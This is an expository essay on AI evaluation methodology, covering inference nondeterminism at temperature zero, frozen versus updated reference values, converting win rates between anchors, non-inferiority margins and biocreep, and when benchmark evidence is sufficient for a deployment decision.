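Even with the weights and the prompt fixed, a language model may give different answers. One reason is that most chatbots are designed to choose each token partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so its answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes an experiment with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

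The differences come from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A different order can change the scores of the possible next tokens very slightly, which matters only when two tokens are almost tied. The model may then pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

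Fixing the seed isn't enough to keep a reference frozen. A seed controls the randomness in sampling but not the order of the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Hardware has an effect too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. According to a summary of the results in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers are enough to shift accuracy that much. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 reduces the variation but doubles the memory the weights take up.

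### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose 62%, from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that, after further work, the slowdown was 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

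The slowdown can be greater when a server handles several users at once. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues propose generating all tokens with the fast routines, then recomputing them in fixed-size blocks only for requests that need repeatable output. If a recomputed token differs, the program goes back to the last one that matched. More than half of the requests in their tests had no mismatches.

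This slowdown matters little for most tests, since a benchmark with 500 prompts can run 60% longer without causing problems. But testers who use a company's hosted model can't switch these routines on themselves, and the company has little reason to slow down its service for everyone else.

The available modes also don't remove every difference. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. They compared the full list of scores for the next token and counted a pair as matching only if every bit was the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of the repeatable configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all of them failed some comparisons. These are the results for Gemma with one of the two sets of attention routines that Qin and colleagues tried in the repeatable modes:

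| Program and mode | Alone or in a batch | Prompt whole or in pieces | Answer while writing it or reading it back | With or without saved work from earlier requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, repeatable | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, repeatable | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
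| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its scheduling and memory management can't change the scores, given some assumptions about the compiler and the chip. The proof covers one fixed set-up on a single GPU. Running the same weights on a different chip or with a newer compiler may give different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a method that gets identical results on different types of GPU by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every chip has to round in the same way.

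A mismatch in this table means that testers can't count on identical answers. The answer may still be the same, since tiny differences in the scores usually don't change the top token.

### How much repeatability a reference needs

A frozen policy can act randomly. The rock-paper-scissors player that picks each move a third of the time is a good reference because its probabilities stay the same, even though its games differ. Variation from server load can also be harmless if it makes the reference slightly better on some runs and slightly worse on others, because testers can average it out with more runs.

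Averaging over more runs doesn't correct for a shift in the reference. Suppose a model scores two points higher on one laboratory's hardware than on another's. With enough runs, each laboratory can reduce its standard error to a tenth of a point, but their results will still differ by two points. The same happens if a provider quietly updates the model. Sarkar notes that he couldn't have distinguished such an update from ordinary variation between runs.

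Testers can check for a shift by saving the reference's answers to, say, 1,000 prompts when they freeze it. Later, they run the live reference on the same prompts and have a judge compare the new answers with the old ones. If nothing has changed, the new answers should win about 50% of the time, and a result outside 47–53% suggests that something has. The check can miss a model that has improved at programming and got worse at poetry by the same amount, so it helps to look at each kind of prompt separately. With fully repeatable software, the check is much more sensitive, because a single changed token reveals a difference in the set-up.

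Repeatability also matters when the candidate and the reference share seeds. If one changed token alters a language-model agent's later actions, a rerun on the same seed may have little in common with the original. Storing the replies for each seed avoids this, as Ding and Feng do in their greenhouse replays.

A stored file can't replace the judge, which has to read each new candidate's answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that tests with model judges generally assume that the same input produces the same output. When Li and colleagues had one model judged repeatedly, its win rate was nearly the same each time, so variation between runs seems to be a minor problem when averaged over 500 prompts. It is a more serious problem if the judge is retired. A developer who runs an old benchmark with a new judge can have all the old answers judged again only if somebody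 kept them.

### A frozen value or the latest one

Some references are values instead of policies. In route planning, testers often compare the value of a program's solution with the best value anyone has found. Rascoussier and colleagues describe two ways to set that reference value, and the choice determines whether a program can get credit for setting a record.

Let z be the length of the route that a program has found and z\* the reference value. Shorter is better. Their measure of the gap is

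gap = (z − z\*) / (z + z\*)

The gap is 0 if the program matches the reference and positive if its route is longer. Before the program has found any valid route, the gap is 1.

If testers freeze z\* before the runs, a program may find a route shorter than z\*, which makes the gap negative. If they set z\* after the runs, to the best value known by then, no route from those runs can be shorter than z\*, so the gap is never negative.

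Suppose the best published route takes 100 minutes, and two programs find routes of 95 and 90 minutes:

| Route found | Gap with the frozen value, z\* = 100 | Gap with the latest value, z\* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 0 | +5.3% |
| 95 minutes | −2.6% | +2.7% |
| 90 minutes | −5.3% | 0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but only the frozen value shows that two of the routes were better than any known before.

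Rascoussier and colleagues' overall score is the average of the gap over the whole run, so a program can set a record and still have a positive score. If it finds no route for the first 6 minutes of an hour-long run and then finds the 95-minute one, its score with the frozen value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.026), or about +0.077. They therefore recommend reporting the final gap as well.

The 8,800 one-hour runs of five program set-ups on 212 problems were scored with both frozen and updated reference values. During the experiment, the programs improved on 54 of the 212 best-known values. 148 runs had negative scores with the frozen values, and none did with the updated ones. Updating the values made all five average scores worse, although the runs were the same. The ranking of the four set-ups that solved the full problem didn't change, either overall or in any of the 60 separate comparisons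 that weren't ties. That is reassuring for this experiment, but about three-quarters of the reference values had stayed the same.

The latest value suits a single study that compares several programs, and the frozen value is better for a record kept over many years. Testers should never mix scores from two snapshots in one table.

### Replacing a reference

Testers eventually need a new reference because the old one has become too weak, as AlpacaEval's did, or because its owner has retired it. They can connect the old scores with the new ones by running both references side by side for a while.

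If scores are amounts, such as money or points, the conversion is simple. Testers run both references on the same tasks. If the new one earns 3 euros more than the old one on average, then a candidate that beat the old one by 5 euros on those tasks beats the new one by 2 euros.

Win rates need a model. Suppose the new anchor beats the old one in 80% of comparisons, and a candidate beat the old one in 90%. The odds of the new anchor beating the old are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the candidate's odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the candidate's odds against the new anchor are the ratio of the two:

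9 / 4 = 2.25, which is a win rate of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%

Like a leaderboard with one anchor, this assumes that a single strength per model accounts for all its results. The prompts, judge and scoring rule must also be the same in both sets of comparisons.

The assumption is most doubtful when the candidate and the new anchor are related. If they were versions of the same model and Bakshi and colleagues' factor of 1.37 applied to the log-odds, the candidate would beat the new anchor in about 75% of comparisons instead of 69%.

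Chance adds further uncertainty. If each win rate comes from 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the predicted 69% runs from about 63% to 74%. Comparing the candidate's answers directly with the new anchor's, in a test of the same size, would give about 66% to 72%. The direct test is therefore the better choice when the candidate's answers are still available, and the conversion is best kept for models whose answers are lost.

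In AlpacaEval's published scores, GPT-4's odds of winning were about 56 times Alpaca-7B's against the first anchor but only about 12 times against the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing the anchor should not change this ratio. But the developers changed the judge and the scoring rule at the same time, so these scores can't show how much each change contributed to the discrepancy.

Testers therefore do better to change one thing at a time and check the conversion on models that have been compared with both anchors. For example, the same judge could compare ten models, from weak to strong, with the old anchor and the new one. If the predicted win rates are close to the observed ones, the conversion is probably safe for similar models. If the predictions fail for the strongest models, testers know not to convert those models' scores.

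Benchmark maintainers can convert scores from an old anchor to a new one at any time if they have stored the old anchor's answers, because the new anchor can still answer the same prompts. If the old anchor is a live opponent on a company's server, they have to finish the conversion before the company retires it. They also need to be more careful with live opponents, because some games produce rock-paper-scissors cycles that make the conversion less reliable.

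San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that developers plan for a benchmark's replacement when they create it, including where they will archive the data and code. They want the version number next to the benchmark's name wherever it appears, and a notice with each update on how to interpret earlier results. They suggest treating any result from before an update as a result on the previous version. Some developers will keep using the old version for a while after an update, so the date of a later result doesn't reliably show which version was used, and whoever reports the result has to state the version.

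Each additional conversion between anchors makes a comparison less precise. Suppose testers replace the anchor five times, and each new anchor beats the previous one in 80% of 1,000 comparisons. They then compare a model tested only against the first anchor with one tested only against the last. Even if the Bradley–Terry model held perfectly, uncertainty from the five conversions alone would turn a predicted win rate of 50% into a range from 41% to 59%.

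## What decision does a pass support?

Even if a reference stays the same and predicts other comparisons well, somebody still has to decide what to do with a candidate that performs about as well as the reference. A clinic may want to replace one program with another, or a regulator may have to decide whether to approve a new product. Both decisions require an exact definition of "about as well".

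### The non-inferiority test

When doctors already have a drug that works, the maker of a cheaper or gentler drug often only needs to show in trials that the new one isn't much worse. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. The *non-inferiority margin*, written ε, is the largest shortfall that still counts as a pass.

Let Δ be the candidate's success rate minus the reference's. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states the test for two AI systems in the same form that *Multiple testing* (2026) gives for a new and a standard drug:

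- the null hypothesis is Δ ≤ −ε, which means that the candidate is worse by the margin or more;
- the alternative is Δ > −ε, which means that any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

Testers begin by assuming that the candidate is too much worse than the reference, and they pass it only if the data rule that out, meaning that the lower confidence bound for Δ is above −ε. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that a one-sided test at the 2.5% level uses the same lower bound as an ordinary 95% interval. At that level, a candidate that is worse by exactly ε has a 2.5% chance of passing.

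Testers should base the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice and set it before they see the data. Otherwise they can pick whichever margin gives the answer they want.

### The same results at two margins

Suppose a clinic uses a program to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and tests a cheaper one on the same 1,000 messages. The old program, which is the reference, sorts 800 correctly and the candidate sorts 790. On 80 messages only the reference is right, and on 70 only the candidate is. So Δ is −1 percentage point, and the two programs differ in correctness on 15% of the messages. The standard error is

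√((0.15 − 0.01²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0122, or about 1.2 points

The 95% interval for Δ runs from −3.4 to +1.4 points. The candidate passes at a margin of 5 points because the interval's lower bound is above −5, but it fails at a margin of 2 points because that bound is below −2.

The failure doesn't show that the candidate is more than 2 points worse. The clinic may simply have tested too few messages. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about

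n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / (ε + Δ)²

messages, where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 2.5% and the 80%. If the candidate really is 1 point worse, a margin of 5 points requires about 740 messages and a margin of 2 points about 11,800.

Some drug trials use wider margins than either of these. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with that of CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. The CAP-IT researchers allowed a shortfall of 8 points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, and the 90% interval reached 3.9 points in the unfavourable direction. The same result would have passed at a margin of 4 points but not at 3.

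### Finding no difference is not a pass

People often test whether the candidate is significantly worse and approve it if the answer is no. Under this rule, a worse candidate is more likely to pass when the test is small. Suppose the clinic had tried only 20 messages, and the old program sorted 16 correctly and the new one 12. If the old program alone was right on six messages and the new one alone on two, the difference isn't statistically significant, although the new program did 20 points worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −46 to +6 points, so the new program would fail if the test had to show that it was worse by no more than a sensible margin.

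*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much the pass rule can matter. The study planned to compare the observed change in success rate with a limit of −2 points. It later added a stricter rule, that the lower confidence bound must be above −2 points. The language models Qwen and DeepSeek met the stricter rule, with bounds of −1.0 and 0.0. Kimi's bound was −5.0, so the study couldn't establish non-inferiority for that model.

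A wide interval isn't evidence of harm either. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested six variants of an agent experiment on the same 15 tasks, with a margin of 0.10. Four of the six failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. There were 90 pairs of runs, but repeating a task doesn't produce a new independent task, so the researchers calculated the pooled interval from 15 groups rather than 90 results. They concluded that the question was still open and that settling it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

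### The reference has to work

A pass means little if the reference is poor. Drug regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), therefore look for evidence that the reference drug worked in earlier trials and that it still works under the conditions of the new trial. An antibiotic that cured most patients twenty years ago may cure far fewer now that bacteria have become resistant, so a new drug could match it today and still be almost useless.

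The airline tasks in τ-bench show why the reference's earlier record matters for AI systems. An agent that returned empty responses passed slightly more of these tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o. If testers had chosen the GPT-4o agent as the reference, the agent that returned empty responses could have passed a non-inferiority test.

A reference with a good record can also perform poorly in a particular test. If a 60-second time limit cuts off half of its answers, as may have happened in Sarkar's study, a poor candidate can match what is left.

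In a drug trial, researchers can check that the reference drug still works as well as it did before by giving a third group a placebo, but this is often unethical when patients need treatment. AI testers rarely have that problem, so they can score an empty reply or a random policy alongside the reference and the candidate, and check that the reference still beats it by about as much as before.

### Letting the reference set the margin

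The reference's advantage over doing nothing also limits how large the margin can reasonably be. If an existing drug cures 70% of patients and a placebo cures 50%, a new drug that is 20 points worse than the existing one is no better than the placebo. Researchers often require the new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's advantage, which gives a margin of 10 points here.

The same calculation works for SlowLab, the simulated greenhouse. The low end of the 95% interval for the numerical optimiser's lead over the grower's setting was 3.62 euros per square metre. Someone who wanted a cheaper method could cautiously allow a loss of half that, or 1.81 euros. Ding and Feng had given a similar figure, saying that a difference of less than 2 euros wouldn't matter in practice.

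Keeping half of the advantage isn't always enough. If a drug saves 90% of patients who would otherwise die, a margin of half that, 45 points, is clearly unacceptable. So the reference's advantage can set an upper limit on the margin, but somebody still has to decide how much loss is tolerable.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, sets its margin at half of the comparator's advantage or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The standard-error term prevents an impossibly strict margin when the comparator's advantage is small, but it could also pass a candidate that is no better than the baseline. If the comparator leads by 1 point and the standard error is also 1 point, the margin is 2 points, twice the lead.

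Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, set their margin from noise alone. They added a controller, a small model that gives advice at set points, to an agent that does biomedical research tasks. The reference was the same agent without the controller, which they ran for several rounds on each benchmark. Their margin is

ε = 2.8σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the reference's average score from round to round and R is the number of rounds. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula. With five rounds, the margin is 1.25σ. If the reference's average varies by 1 point from round to round, the candidate may be up to 1.25 points worse. If it varies by 4 points, the candidate may be 5 points worse, even though a lost answer matters just as much to a biologist in both cases.

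In their results on protocolqa2, a set of questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, the reference varied by 2.1 points over five rounds, so the margin was about 2.6 points. A controller called JEV passed with a lower bound of −2.4 points. On SeqQA, which tests reasoning about biological sequences, the only two reference rounds had nearly the same score, so the margin was 0.23 points. A controller called LAYA failed that test with a lower bound of −0.5 points, although it scored 0.4 points above the reference.

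A noisier reference increases the loss that a pass allows. Running the reference more times measures it more precisely, which reduces that loss and makes the test stricter. More noise doesn't necessarily make passing more likely, though, because it can also widen the candidate's interval. On protocolqa2, for example, five of the six controllers failed.

Hou and colleagues also tested a controller that never intervenes. It should have passed, because the agent should perform as well with it as without it, but it failed on four of the five benchmarks where they gave a verdict. These failures suggest that the test wasn't precise enough for those margins.

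*CoVeR* (2026) used non-inferiority tests, specified in advance, to compare an agent that checks its work selectively with one that uses its full budget for checking. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the test was inconclusive at a margin of 1 point because that margin was below the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. In this design, more noise makes the test harder to pass but doesn't change the permitted loss.

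### Five approvals in a row

A margin that is harmless in one comparison can add up over several if each approved system becomes the next reference. Suppose the first program sorts 90% of messages correctly, and each of five successors is 2 points worse than the last. The fifth successor sorts 80% correctly, although no comparison involved a difference of more than 2 points.

Whether this happens depends on the margin. If the margin is 2 points, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and five such passes in a row are extremely unlikely. If the margin is 5 points and the two programs differ in correctness on 15% of messages, a test with 1,000 messages passes each successor about 69% of the time and all five about 16% of the time. With 2,000 messages, these figures rise to 93% and about 71%. The larger test works as intended, because a loss of 2 points is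 within the margin. The error is reusing the margin with a new starting point each time.

Statisticians who study drug trials call this gradual loss of quality "biocreep". It isn't inevitable, since successors can also be better than the systems they replace. The risk is greatest when developers have a reason to give up as much quality as the margin allows. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a method as an efficiency gain if it is non-inferior and uses less of at least one resource. A company that used this rule to cut costs every few months could lose a little quality each time.

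The simplest remedy is to keep the first reference and also test every successor against it. With 2,000 messages and a 5-point margin, the second successor, which is 4 points below the original, would already fail this test about four times in five. Stored answers make the test possible even after the original program is gone. The same precaution would improve the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lets one model serve as the safety reference for another.

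Such chains form under American rules for medical devices. A maker can get most medium-risk devices onto the market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the *predicate*. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and some chains go back to devices sold before the current law was passed in 1976.

DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip whose metal surfaces rub against each other, reached the American market this way without a clinical trial of its own. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. The recall shows that a device can resemble approved ones in the respects a regulator checks and still fail in a way that matters to patients. It doesn't show that quality fell a little with each comparison, since a new design can also fail suddenly.

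Most AI-based devices on the FDA's public list also came through this route. Some chains start from stronger evidence than others. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, after a 900-patient trial with accuracy targets set in advance. Later programs can use it as their predicate. If the FDA also requires each of them to meet fixed accuracy targets, the standard can't drop from one program to the next, as it did with the five message-sorting programs.

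### When evidence settles a decision

Larger samples and better margins deal with uncertainty about the score. But even an exact score may not be enough to decide. Suppose the clinic is considering two candidates that each sort 790 of 1,000 messages correctly:

| Candidate | Correct | Emergencies marked as routine | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 790 | 0 | Use it |
| Y | 790 | 40 | Don't use it |

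All of X's mistakes are routine messages marked as urgent, which waste a nurse's time. Y leaves 40 patients with emergencies waiting. If the clinic sees only the number of correct answers, it can't tell X from Y, so no rule based on that number can lead it to the right decision about both.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a general condition. Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a system s, and D(s) the right action for that system. The benchmark is complete for the decision if and only if there is a rule φ such that

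D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s that could be the one under test

A rule φ can map each result to the right action only if all systems with the same result need the same action. If two systems had the same result but needed different actions, φ would have to return two different actions for the same input. If there are no such pairs, φ can assign to each possible result the one action that fits every system with that result.

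Testers therefore can't solve the problem with more statistics on the same evidence. A ranking or confidence interval calculated only from the 790 correct answers is identical for X and Y. Counting missed emergencies helps because it distinguishes them.

Mansouri and Arai tried the idea on Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests. They used each compound's results on seven tests as the evidence and its result on an eighth, which detects a cell's response to damage, as the decision. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% contained compounds that differed on the eighth, so by the strict condition the evidence was nearly always incomplete.

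Yet a rule that gave each group its most common verdict was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds. The strict condition can fail because of a few rare exceptions, so it is a poor guide to how often a decision would be wrong. But the low error rate is only weak evidence that the seven tests are useful. Mansouri and Arai found that the best rule based on those tests made only about 15% fewer errors than a rule that gave every compound the same verdict.

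The test on JARVIS, a collection of materials data, used predictions of how much energy it takes to form a material to decide whether its band gap, an electrical property, was above a threshold. Giving each material the most common answer among materials with similar predictions produced errors in 20.3% of cases. When only the clear cases were decided this way and the band gap was looked up for the rest, errors fell to 0.128%. Only 2.46% of materials were clear cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking up the answer. In the paper's calculation, this is worthwhile if one measurement costs less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. For the toxicity data, where mistakes were rarer, the limit was 1.18%.

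For AI systems, someone can nearly always imagine a program that gets the same score as the candidate and then does something terrible. If every such program counted, no benchmark would be complete, so the condition is useful only if testers can rule some programs out. Mansouri and Arai allow for this by considering only admissible cases. In one of their simulations, the benchmark settled the decision for 16.1% of candidates. Adding a correct assumption about how a hidden property depended on the measured one raised this to 97.0%, without errors. Correct knowledge of how a system works can therefore complete a weak benchmark.

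### Why inferences from benchmarks do not chain

Testers often try to fill gaps in a benchmark with evidence from other studies. Reynolds warns that two sound inferences may not combine into a sound one. He writes this as

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that the evidence is good enough to rely on inference C for the stated purpose, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second.

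Suppose a law firm wants a language model to look for risky clauses in contracts. On a benchmark, the model misses 5% of them, the same as the reference. In a separate study at the firm, senior lawyers who reviewed junior colleagues' work caught 80% of the clauses the juniors had missed. The firm can't multiply 5% by the remaining 20% and conclude that only 1% of risky clauses would reach a client, because senior lawyers may catch a different share of the clauses the model misses.

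The conclusion may be wrong even if both studies are correct. The lawyers learned to look for the mistakes that junior colleagues make, and may trust a model's well-written summary too much. If they catch only 40% of the model's omissions, 3% of risky clauses will go unnoticed. Some clauses may also be hard for both the model and the lawyers, so the lawyers would be more likely to miss the ones the model omits.

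Reynolds wants the end of one study to match the start of the next in system, population, conditions, outcome and period before the two are connected. Where they don't match, someone must provide evidence for the missing step. The studies' assumptions must also be compatible, and the final estimate must account for the uncertainty in both and any dependence between them. In the law firm's case, the benchmark tests a model working alone, while the review study examines people correcting other people.

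The firm could instead have lawyers review the model's work on a sample of its own contracts and count the risky clauses they miss. That study would replace the chain for this decision. The benchmark might still help the firm choose which model to try, but the final estimate wouldn't depend on it.

Developers and users often hold different parts of the evidence, so neither can check all of it alone. Reynolds wants developers to keep the details needed for later decisions. For example, a firm that mostly handles leases can do little with an average miss rate of 5% if the report doesn't show how often the model missed risky clauses in leases.

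### When the reference is the alternative

Defenders of relative tests can reply that many decisions are comparative. The clinic already uses a message-sorting program. If it only has to decide whether to replace that program with a new one, it may only need to know how much better or worse the new one is. The answer would be the same whether the old and new programs sorted 80% and 79% of messages correctly or 95% and 94%, as long as every mistake was equally harmful.

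The costs involved in the decision can determine the margin. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, the candidate costs €2,000 a month less to run, and each extra mistake costs €10 in staff time. A shortfall of 1 point means 100 more mistakes, or €1,000, so the clinic breaks even at 2 points. If a mistake costs only €4, it breaks even at 5 points. The interval for the clinic's results runs from −3.4 to +1.4 points, so the candidate passes if a mistake costs €4 but fails if it costs €10.

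A clinic may still have good reason to switch to a new program that fails. At €10 per mistake, the best estimate is that the switch costs €1,000 in mistakes and saves €2,000. A clinic that can easily switch back might reasonably try the new program for a month, but a regulator that can't easily withdraw an approval has more reason to insist on the lower bound.

This reply is convincing when the reference is what people would otherwise use and the test counts every outcome that matters, in the conditions of actual use. Candidate Y does only 1 point worse than the old program overall, so a test that counts only correct answers would give it the same result as X. With a separate margin for missed emergencies, the comparison could support the decision.

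The clinic may also have other options, such as asking a nurse to read every message if both programs miss too many emergencies. Finding that the new program is as good as the old one doesn't help the clinic decide whether to do that.

The reference on a chatbot leaderboard is seldom the real alternative to the system being tested. Developers chose these references, called anchors, to separate models well, and a company reading the results may never have considered using the anchor. If the company is deciding whether to offer an automated medical adviser for the first time, the alternative is to offer none. A 50% win rate against the anchor would not show whether patients would be better off with the adviser or without it.
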